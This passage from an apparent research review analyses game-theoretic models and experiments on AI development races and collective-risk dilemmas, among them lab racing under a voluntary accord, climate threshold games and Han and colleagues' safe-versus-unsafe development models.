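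None of these terms limits speed. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though its text says laws might follow. Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

The companies agreed to fix the problems that their controls and audits reveal, which could still slow a lab down if it stopped training until it had fixed them. The Accord doesn't require it to stop, and in the model a lab has every reason to keep training while it fixes problems.

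Audits could instead push labs to do more safety research. If every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall to about 46% if the labs kept their research share at 50%, but they raise it to 75%, the most they can. They do this because greater safety makes a month's delay less valuable, while the prize stays as attractive as before. With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%.

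At this point the labs have no computing power left for customers, which does not lower their payoffs in the model because Gan leaves out customer revenue. A real lab needs that revenue to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let them form a self-regulatory organisation. They could use it to negotiate a common limit on speed, if competition law allowed it. Gan thinks regulators could treat standards for the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

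### Where the numbers come from

Four of the model's inputs come from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They offered these numbers as an example and said they were highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's example | 18 months at full speed; 75% risk at full speed; 40% risk under regulation; three labs |
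| Assumed by Gan | 50% research share when racing; 5% safety share; growth of computing power; equal state and step hazards; size of the prize; discount rate |
| Fitted to the above | Rate of safety learning; effect of a lead on the odds of winning |

The racing labs' 18 months and 75% risk are assumptions rather than findings, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make labs race at exactly that speed. Discounting and the uncounted hazard give a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest has to supply the remaining 7.5 points. The model's contribution is its estimate of how labs with these incentives would behave under other rules.

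The results depend heavily on the 40% figure, because it determines how quickly labs learn about safety. Lifland and colleagues gave it as the risk under a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps that risk. The system would slow labs down, but it would also encourage them to withdraw misaligned models and choose safer designs. Gan attributes the whole reduction from 75% to 40% to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. If other measures account for part of the reduction, labs learn less from each month of delay than he assumes. At three quarters of his rate of learning, labs race at the 95% maximum and the risk is 89%.

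For some inputs, such as a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength makes labs settle at a 50% research share. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same 75% risk in less time, so each month of exposure is more dangerous and hurrying avoids more of the risk. With a 9-month takeoff period, V is highest at a research share of 16% and falls beyond that, so a lab whose rivals are at 50% does better by either racing as fast as it can or slowing almost to a stop. At the baseline contest strength, all three labs race at 95%. Short takeoffs are plausible, since the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months.

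The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%. A month of delay at a 50% share is then worth less than 0.75%, and discounting and the uncounted hazard alone push labs past that speed. When the contest is removed first, its share of the gap falls from 69% at a risk of 25% to 35% at a risk of 15%, and to zero at the limit. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of catastrophe are 5% to 10%, but he argues that his figure should be higher because it applies only if a full-speed takeoff happens.

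A longer takeoff changes the results little. If takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk to 4%.

Assuming that each lab keeps a constant research share makes the common rule look better than it might be in practice. By Gan's formulas, labs at a 0.06% share spend about 64 of the 69 months in the first half of the capability scale. The second half, where most of the danger lies, takes them less than five months, only two months more than at full speed. This does no harm in the model, because labs learn as much about safety each month from weak models as from strong ones. Lifland and colleagues criticise limits based on a constant share for adding most of the time early. They consider time more valuable late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with alignment research.

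They also estimate that the United States could slow down alone for about a year before China caught up. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common rule is a research share of 7.7%, and the risk rises from 5.8% to 47%. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap of 15% from January 2027. They expect the cap to delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used the time to put a more durable policy in place.

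## Groups that must contribute to avert a shared loss

The labs in Gan's model respond to a greater danger because he assumes that they maximise their expected payoff. Experimenters can use the collective-risk game to check how people respond. In this game, members of a group pay towards a common target and may all lose their remaining money if the group misses it. Researchers designed the game to study climate negotiations, and most work on it concerns climate policy.

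### The first experiment

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. They put participants in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every member paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, members kept whatever they had not paid in. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group, and they knew the odds from the start. The money that successful groups collected went towards a newspaper advertisement about climate change, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

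Each member's fair share of the target is €20, or €2 a round. The table compares a member's expected payoff if everyone pays a fair share with the expected payoff if nobody pays.

| Chance of loss if the target is missed | Nobody pays | Everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The groups that failed when the risk of loss was 90% fell only slightly short of the target. If six members pay €18 each, the account holds €108 and each member keeps €2.20 on average, less than if nobody had paid. When the risk was 10%, members did best to keep their money, yet many still paid. Some may have wanted to fund the advertisement.

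At a 50% risk the two averages are equal, but people who dislike risk should prefer a certain €20. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, asked 400 students a hypothetical version of this choice with no group involved. In each of the four treatments, 58% to 65% said they would rather pay €20 than face a 50% chance of losing €40. If Milinski's participants felt the same way, most would have paid €20 to remove the risk if they could have done so on their own, but in the experiment this worked only if five other people paid too.

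### Which outcomes are equilibria

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria for every probability of loss p below 100%. Either nobody pays, or the group pays exactly €120 in total and no member pays more than €40 × p.

When the group is exactly on target, a member who pays €x keeps €(40 − x) for certain. If that member pays nothing instead, the group misses the target, and the member loses the €40 with probability p and so expects to keep €40(1 − p). Paying is at least as good only if x is no more than 40p. Six members can therefore raise at most €240p, which reaches the €120 target only if p is at least 50%.

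When the risk of loss is 90%, each member would pay up to €36, so the equal division of the €120 and many unequal ones are equilibria. At 50%, the equal division is the only one that is an equilibrium. At 10%, no member would pay more than €4, so the group could raise at most €24.

A larger danger thus makes success an equilibrium, but it does not remove the equilibrium in which nobody pays. Above 50%, the game resembles a stag hunt with six players. Suppose that a member must choose at the outset between paying €20 and paying nothing, and that it thinks the other five will pay exactly €100 between them with probability c, and otherwise too little for its own €20 to help. It should pay if

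c ≥ (1 − p)/p

A player must be at least 67% confident that all five others will contribute when p is 60%, but only 11% confident when p is 90%. If the other five decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to contribute in the first case and 64% in the second.

By this measure, success at 90% should have been fairly easy. But members could pay a little less than their share and hope others would make up the difference. Huynh and colleagues show that a member who pays less has a higher expected payoff than one in the same group who pays more, whether or not the group succeeds. They also cite simulations in which players who hold back early and catch up later do better than those who pay €2 every round. Waiting is risky for the group because nobody can pay more than €4 a round. If all six pay nothing for the first five rounds, they can reach €120 only if each pays the maximum in every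 remaining round.

### When paying can spread through a population

People may also copy whoever does better instead of calculating their best choice. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) models a large population whose members meet in random groups of N. Each member contributes either a fraction c of their endowment or nothing. A group with at least M contributors is safe. In any other group, there is a probability r that all members lose what they have left. Strategies that earn more become more common.

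A member's payment changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members pay. If a fraction x of the population pays, the probability of this is

Γ(x) = K x^(M−1) (1 − x)^(N−M)

where K is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from N − 1. Paying costs c and prevents the loss with probability rΓ(x), so payers do better than non-payers when

rΓ(x) > c

Γ is largest when x is (M − 1)/(N − 1). For groups of six that need three payers, this is 40%, and Γ is then 10 × 0.4² × 0.6³ = 0.3456. If paying costs a tenth of the endowment, non-payers always earn more and paying dies out when r is below 0.1/0.3456, or about 29%.

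Above 29%, contributors do worse than non-contributors when they are rare, because their groups usually fail anyway, and when they are very common, because their groups would usually succeed without them. Contributing spreads once the share of contributors passes a lower level, and the share then settles at a higher one. The figures below are calculated from the formula, and the last column combines the probability that a group fails with the probability of loss after failure.

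| Chance of loss after failure, r | Share of payers needed for paying to spread | Share at which it settles | Overall chance of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never spreads | 0% | 25% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% | 13% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% | 7% |
| 90% | 13% | 72% | 5% |

In this example, a greater danger leaves people safer, provided that enough of them contribute at the start. In Gan's model, the labs' extra care only roughly offset the added danger. Safety costs much less here, because half of a group can protect everyone by giving up a tenth of their money.

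In an infinite population, universal free-riding is stable no matter how high the risk is. Santos and Pacheco find that a population of 50 can escape it, because random events and mistakes sometimes produce enough contributors to cross the lower level. When the risk is high, most members of such a population contribute most of the time, whatever the starting point.

Contributions are harder to sustain in larger groups, because each member is less likely to determine whether the group succeeds. If half of the group must contribute and c stays at 0.1, the minimum r rises from 29% for groups of six to 42% for groups of 12, 61% for 24 and 86% for 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that several agreements among small groups of countries may work better than one global agreement. In their model, though, each group suffers only from its own failure. If any group's failure could bring a catastrophe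 on everyone, members of a successful group could still lose everything, so they would have less reason to contribute.

*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most such models hold the risk r fixed while behaviour changes. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026) lets the risk and the cost of cooperating change with the level of cooperation. In this model, people can sustain cooperation even at low risk if the cost is very low. But the population can always end up with no cooperation and maximum risk, and whether it does depends partly on how many people cooperate at the start.

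### An uncertain loss and an uncertain threshold

Groups in Milinski's experiment knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when people don't know this threshold and, separately, when they don't know how bad the loss will be.

The experiment divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student started with €31 and could contribute up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten others at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, each member made a nonbinding proposal for the group total and a nonbinding pledge of their own contribution. All members then contributed once, at the same time.

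In some treatments, a computerised wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after the students had contributed, with every value in the range equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Average proposal | Average pledged by group | Average contributed by group | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 |
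| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 |

Groups contributed half as much when they didn't know the threshold, even though their members proposed and pledged more, while not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, 16 contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had at most a 20% chance. Two groups that knew the threshold failed to reach it, and in each of them a single member had contributed much less than pledged.

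To see why the threshold matters so much, consider a member deciding whether to withhold one expensive chip:

1. If the threshold is known and the group has exactly 150 chips, withholding one saves €1 but costs the member the full €15, plus the €0.05 return on the chip.
2. If the loss is somewhere between €10 and €20, the member still causes it by withholding the chip. The average loss is still €15, so the comparison is the same.
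3. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, withholding one chip raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. This costs the member €0.15 on average, plus the €0.05 return, and it still saves €1.

In the third case, the chip is worth €0.20 to each of the ten members, or €2 in all. A member who withholds it gains €0.80 while the group as a whole loses, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In theory, members end up contributing nothing, because if everyone gives only the ten cheap chips, the group has 100 chips and no chance of safety, and even a cheap chip costs more than it returns. In practice, about a third of the students gave nothing and slightly more gave exactly ten chips.

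If the threshold range is w chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €(15/w + 0.05) to the member who contributes it. This covers the chip's €1 cost only if w is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this cutoff in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges centred on 150 chips.

| Threshold range | Value of an expensive chip to its contributor | Result in ten groups | Members who gave at least what they pledged |
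|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 at the threshold | 8 safe | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 safe, 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | Catastrophe in all | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | Catastrophe in all | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | One with a 7% chance of safety | 18% |

Behaviour changed sharply between the second and third rows, at the predicted threshold. The results are less clear-cut just inside that threshold, where six of the ten groups at 145–155 did not make themselves safe.

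The position of the line also depends on the size of the loss. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €95 would make full contribution an equilibrium even for the 100–200 range, while the group would gain from full contribution at any loss above €5. Between those two figures, full safety would benefit the group, but individuals would not have enough incentive to contribute fully. The experiments kept the average loss at €15, so they do not test whether a much larger one would restore cooperation.

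### Later tests

In later experiments, groups could talk and played more than one round. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell used Milinski's group size, endowment and rounds, but a group that failed lost 90% of its remaining money for certain. This has the same expected payoff as a 90% chance of losing everything. Members could make non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Nine of ten groups reached a known target of $120, compared with five of ten in the original experiment, where members could not communicate.

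*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports that groups did better when they could communicate. Communication made cooperative players more willing to keep contributing when their group was behind, but it did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

When the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three of Hurlstone and colleagues' ten groups paid $120 or more. Free-riding explains little of this, because in their model even a group maximising its joint expected payoff would pay only about $107 and accept a 56% chance of catastrophe. Complete safety would cost everything the members had. Groups paid $101 on average, far above the $11 predicted for self-interested players. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, groups contributed 77 chips, although they would have done best to contribute 200. Seeing one another's payments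 over ten rounds may have helped Hurlstone's groups to cooperate.

Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups better information halfway through. Seven of ten groups paid at least $120 after learning that the target lay between $108 and $132, but only four of ten did so after learning that it lay between $84 and $156. Even with the narrower range, only two groups paid the $132 needed for complete safety.

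Knowing the threshold isn't always enough for a group to reach it. In another experiment, with 750 people, Hurlstone, White and Newell (*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*) gave each member of a five-person group 40 tokens. All 25 groups with a known target of 100 tokens reached it, but only 64% of groups with a known target of 150 did. With the lower target, a member who contributes a fair share keeps 20 tokens, while a member of a group where nobody contributes keeps 4. With the higher target, a fair share leaves only 10, so a member needs to be 33% confident in the others before contributing, up from 11%.

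Uncertainty about the threshold reduced success further at the higher target. Only 28% of groups contributed 150 tokens when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. At the lower target, a range of 50 to 150 did not significantly reduce contributions. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier repeated games.

### How the game differs from a race

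Members of these groups are tempted to contribute less only because they can keep the money. Contributing less than the others doesn't win them a prize, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose the whole prize to a faster rival.

Suppose we add a prize of €W to Milinski's game for whoever pays least, split equally in a tie and lost in a catastrophe. If everyone pays €20, each member ends up with 20 + W/6 euros. A member who pays nothing would keep €40 and win the whole prize, but the group would miss its target and risk losing everything with probability p, so that member's expected payoff is (1 − p)(40 + W). At a 70% chance of loss, paying nothing is better once the prize exceeds €60. At 90%, no prize is large enough, because a 10% chance of the whole prize is worth less than a guaranteed sixth of it.

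This deterrent is so strong because the threshold applies to the group's total. When contributions exactly meet the threshold, any member who contributes less raises the chance of loss from zero to p. By contrast, a developer that joins a race usually adds only part of the danger, and sometimes none.

The same rule lets careful members make up for a careless one. At a 90% chance of loss, it is an equilibrium for five members to pay €24 each while the sixth pays nothing. Developers can't make up for a rival in this way when the rival's own system may cause the catastrophe.

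## A repeated race in which unsafe developers risk only their own payoff

In the climate experiments, every member of a group that missed its target faced the loss. A developer that cuts corners may instead harm only itself, for example if its product fails and its customers move to a rival. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with this kind of private risk. Researchers have since extended the model and tested a version of it on people.

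### The race and its payoffs

Two developers compete over many rounds. In each round, each develops either safely, which costs c and moves it forward one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it forward s steps. The speed advantage s is greater than 1. The first developer to complete W steps wins a prize B, and developers that finish together split it. The developers also share market income b each round, in proportion to their speed.

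Unsafe development can lead to a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned, while the other developer loses nothing. The probability of a setback is p for a developer that never takes precautions and p/2 for one that skips them half the time.

Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round. A developer that is always unsafe needs only W/s rounds to finish, so a prize it wins is worth sB/W per round, compared with B/W for a safe developer. In a short race, B/W is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. If B/W is 100 and we ignore income and costs, the payoffs are:

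- Both safe: R = 50
- Unsafe against a safe rival: T = (1 − p) × 100s
- Safe against an unsafe rival: S = 0
- Both unsafe: P = (1 − p) × 50s

Both developers earn more when both are safe than when both are unsafe if R is greater than P, which means when p is above

1 − 1/s

### Which behaviour spreads

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever earns more, as in Santos and Pacheco's model. In their population of 100 developers, one developer at a time compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

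1/(1 + e^(−βd))

where d is how much more the other earns and β is how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0.1, a developer copies another that earns 10 more with a probability of 73%, and one that earns 10 less with a probability of 27%. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

The developers choose among three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer acts safely in the first round and then copies what its rival did in the previous round.

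Random trials are so rare that everyone usually has the same strategy, and a newcomer's strategy either dies out or takes over. To take over, it has to pass through every share of the population from 1% to 99%. Averaged over that whole course, a developer is equally likely to meet either strategy. In a large population, safety therefore replaces unsafe development more easily than the reverse if safety is risk-dominant, meaning that R + S is greater than T + P. With the payoffs above, 50 must exceed (1 − p) × 150s, so p must be above

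1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Probability of a setback, p | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, unsafe against safe | 120 | 75 | 45 | 15 |
| R, both safe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| P, both unsafe | 60 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| S, safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Behaviour that spreads | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

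When the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe development spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that a short race needs regulation only there. Mutual safety becomes a Nash equilibrium at 67%, but until the risk reaches 78% the population still drifts towards the other equilibrium, where both developers are unsafe.

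Both developers being unsafe remains an equilibrium at any private risk p below 100%. A safe developer gets nothing against an unsafe rival, so even a small chance of keeping half the prize is better. A greater private risk can therefore make safety spread, even though being unsafe is still the best reply to an unsafe rival.

A larger speed advantage raises both thresholds. At s = 3, they are 67% and 89%. Adding developers raises only the upper one, which for N developers becomes

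1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

With s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 88% for three developers and 94% for five. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, and that developer takes the whole prize.

Conditional safety does not change the thresholds in a short race, because an unsafe rival takes the lead in the first round and copying it afterwards only keeps the gap from growing. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can deter a rival from racing because they respond at once, whereas in this repeated race the response comes a round late and even the smallest lead wins everything.

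The lower threshold depends on measuring payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, which makes their prize worth more per round, as if they could immediately start another race. If they raced only once and didn't mind waiting for the prize, two unsafe developers would share (1 − p)B while two safe ones would share B, so safety would be better for both at any p above zero. The upper threshold for two developers would then be 67%, however much faster unsafe development is.

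### When the race is long

When the finish is very far off, the prize adds little to each round's payoff and the market income matters most. Han and colleagues use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. Two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, because each gets half the income and pays the cost of safety. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each if they avoid a setback. When only one developer is unsafe, it earns 2.4 and the safe one earns 0.6.

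Safety is better for both developers when p is above 50%, compared with 33% in the short race. But "always safe" spreads against "always unsafe" once p reaches 64%, instead of 78%, because a safe developer that falls behind still earns something. When p exceeds 70%, a developer facing an unsafe rival expects to earn less than 0.6 by being unsafe, so it does better to be safe. Mutual unsafe development is then no longer an equilibrium.

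Conditional safety now spreads against "always unsafe" whenever p is above 25%. It loses a little in the first round and then earns as much as its unsafe rival. It also avoids any setback, because the payoff formula doesn't apply one to a developer that starts safe, turns unsafe and finishes second.

Between 25% and 50%, this reverses the dilemma, making the population safe even though developers would earn more if all were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in this range. Their conclusion depends on the setback not applying to conditionally safe developers that have turned unsafe. If it did apply, their strategy would spread only above 50%, and the reversal would disappear. The calculation also leaves out harm to customers and the public.

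Monitoring has a strong effect in a long race. Suppose inspectors catch an unsafe developer in half of all rounds, and the developer loses its income for those rounds. "Always safe" then spreads however small p is, even though developers would earn more from unsafe development when p is below 33%. In a short race, losing a few rounds' income matters little compared with the prize, so the thresholds stay the same.

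### When the setback becomes a shared catastrophe

Han and colleagues also consider a setback that harms the safe developer. They multiply the payoff of a safe developer facing an unsafe one by 1 − γp, where γ is the fraction of its payoff that the safe developer loses in a setback. At γ = 0 only the unsafe developer bears the risk, and at γ = 1 both developers lose their entire payoff in a setback.

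In the long race at p = 80%, an unsafe developer facing an unsafe rival expects 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the risk is private, a safe developer facing the same rival gets 0.6, so being safe is better. If the catastrophe is shared, the safe developer's payoff falls to 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and being unsafe is better, because the safe developer's precautions still reduce its payoff but no longer protect it.

At γ = 1, both payoffs in this comparison are multiplied by 1 − p, so that factor cancels and unsafe development is the best reply to an unsafe rival at every p below 100%. The loss cancelled in the same way in the build-or-pause game when the rival built.

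| Long race | Private risk | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety is better for both | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Mutual safety is an equilibrium | Above 58% | Above 58% |
| "Always safe" spreads | Above 64% | Above 74% |
| "Conditionally safe" spreads | Above 25% | Above 50% |
| Mutual unsafe development is an equilibrium | Up to 70% | At any p below 100% |

The table shows the equilibria between "always safe" and "always unsafe". Han and colleagues see an advantage in sharing the risk, because it raises the threshold for conditional safety from 25% to 50%. Safety also becomes better for both developers at 50%, so they no longer hold back when unsafe development would earn them more. But sharing the risk also weakens the incentive to be safe at every level of danger, which is a serious problem if the catastrophe also harms people outside the race.

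In the short race, sharing the risk leaves both thresholds unchanged because a safe developer facing an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose. Han and colleagues describe their results as robust to this change. But the distinction between private and shared risk matters whenever the loser of a race still has something to protect. For example, each developer might have another business worth 100 per round, which it would lose in a setback of its own or in a shared catastrophe. With s = 1.5, unsafe development against an unsafe rival then yields (1 − p) × 175. Under private risk, a safe developer keeps its 100, so safe development is better once p is above 43%. Under shared risk, it keeps only (1 − p) × 100, so unsafe development is better at every p.

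The result also depends on how the developers' risks combine. Han and colleagues set the probability of catastrophe at p whether one developer is unsafe or both are. If each unsafe developer instead created an independent risk of p, matching an unsafe rival would again reduce a developer's chance of survival, from 1 − p to (1 − p)². In the long race, mutual unsafe development would then stop being an equilibrium when p exceeds 70%, the same limit as under private risk.

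### Incentives and networks

Later papers keep the risk private and let developers influence each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets a safe developer slow an unsafe rival as punishment, but doing so also slows the punisher. In a short race, a punishment severe enough to stop both makes safety spread throughout the dilemma zone. If punishment slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, however, it also suppresses unsafe development at low risk, where developers would earn more without precautions. Rewards that speed up other safe developers avoid this over-regulation, but rewarders gain ground on unsafe developers only if a reward adds more speed than the giver loses. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues,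 2021) offers another remedy, which is to punish only developers that break a pledge to be safe. Openly unsafe developers then go unpunished when the risk is low, and in the dilemma zone safety spreads because those who pledge are safe only with others who do. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in networks. In a short race, unsafe development becomes rarer if a few developers have many competitors and most have few, but it changes little on a grid where all have the same number. The benefit largely disappears if developers compare their average payoff per competitor instead of their total. Making a few of the best-connected developers permanently safe reduces unsafe development further. In a long race, making one of them permanently safe is usually enough to make everyone safe, even when developers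 would earn more by being unsafe.

### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people play a race in which unsafe developers risk only their own payoff. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs as competing companies. In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw each other's choice.

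A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. The payoffs for each round were the same as in the long race above. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, in which case it lost everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 90%, a winner that had been unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 30% risk.

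| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safety more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk to affect their choices, but those who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to develop unsafely.

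Unsafe choices were significantly more common in the 10% treatment than in the other two, but this is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing how people behaved in the first two, and used a different mix of participants. South Africans made up 69% of participants in the 10% treatment, compared with 23% in the 60% treatment. Once the analysis accounted for nationality, sex, age and attitudes to risk, the differences between treatments were no longer significant.

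The rival's previous choice was a better predictor. After a rival chose unsafe development, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 70%. Participants whose first choice was unsafe were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

The effect in the paper's title is less certain. After a round in which both companies had been safe, being one step further behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% probability to 57%. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out participants' first choices (p = 0.11). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated association was reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory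 and caution against interpreting them as cause and effect.

Comparing winners with losers doesn't show whether players reacted to their position either. *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which language models play the same game, notes that in the human data, winners chose unsafe development 16 percentage points more often than losers. Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so this gap would appear even if nobody reacted to their position.

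### How behaviour compares with the equilibria

Domingos and Han first work out the equilibria for players who are either always safe or always unsafe. In a race of average length:

1. Two safe players each get half the prize and 1 point per round, or 50 + 9 = 59.
2. An unsafe player facing a safe one gets (1 − p)(100 + 9 × 2.4) = 121.6(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is an equilibrium if this is no more than 59, which means when p is at least 51.5%.
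3. Two unsafe players each get (1 − p)(50 + 9 × 2) = 68(1 − p).
4. A safe player facing an unsafe one gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. Mutual unsafe development is an equilibrium if 68(1 − p) is at least 5.4, which means when p is at most 92.1%.

When p is below 51.5%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be unsafe. Between 51.5% and 92.1% there are two equilibria, and above 92.1% the only equilibrium is mutual safety. Because the prize here counts once per race instead of once per round, mutual safety already gives a higher payoff than mutual unsafe development when p is above 13.2%.

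| Maximum risk | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, unsafe against safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| R, both safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P, both unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| S, safe against unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Equilibria | Unsafe only | Both | Both |
| Risk-dominant action | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |

The treatments at 60% and 90% have the same two equilibria, so similar behaviour in both does not contradict this theory, but the incentives are very different. Suppose a participant expected a 56% chance of facing a rival who is always unsafe, matching the share of unsafe choices in both groups, and a 44% chance of facing one who is always safe. At a maximum risk of 60%, always being unsafe would earn about 37 points and always being safe about 29. At 90%, always being safe would still earn about 29, but always being unsafe would earn only 9. Participants' choices barely changed between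 the two treatments, even though the better of these strategies was to be unsafe at 60% and safe at 90%.

At a 10% risk, unsafe development is the better choice whether the rival is safe or unsafe, yet participants chose safety more than a third of the time. Mutual safety is the only equilibrium when the risk is above 92.1%, but the experiment had no treatment in that range, so it does not test whether unsafe development disappears there.

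Participants could also mix safe and unsafe choices, which makes a player who is always safe easier to exploit. A player who is unsafe once and then always safe finishes half a step ahead of such a rival. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, this player has a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of 99, compared with 59 for staying level with the rival.

Domingos and Han therefore add two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. With these strategies included, "always safe" is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. In the 10% and 60% treatments, both players start unsafe and stay unsafe in every equilibrium. In the 90% treatment, the only equilibrium is for both players to start safe and then copy each other.

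Starting safe works well at 90% partly because the loser of the race faces less risk than the winner. Against an always-unsafe rival, a player who starts safe and then copies the rival's moves stays half a step behind and faces no risk. Over nine rounds, this player earns 16.6 points, while playing unsafe from the start would have an expected payoff of 6.8. If the catastrophe were shared, finishing second would not protect the player.

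When players strongly favour whatever earns more, the evolutionary model with these four strategies predicts unsafe choices in 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% of rounds at maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. People behaved very differently. In the version of the model that fits the data best, players copy each other almost at random, choosing a strategy that earns 50 points more only 62% of the time, and they try a random strategy 5% of the time. That much randomness pulls all three predictions towards the middle of the range, so a good fit is weak evidence that people reason as the model assumes.

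The experiment kept the competition the same throughout, so it can't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was caused by competition. It also didn't test how people respond when their unsafe choices endanger others.

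## Language models as players

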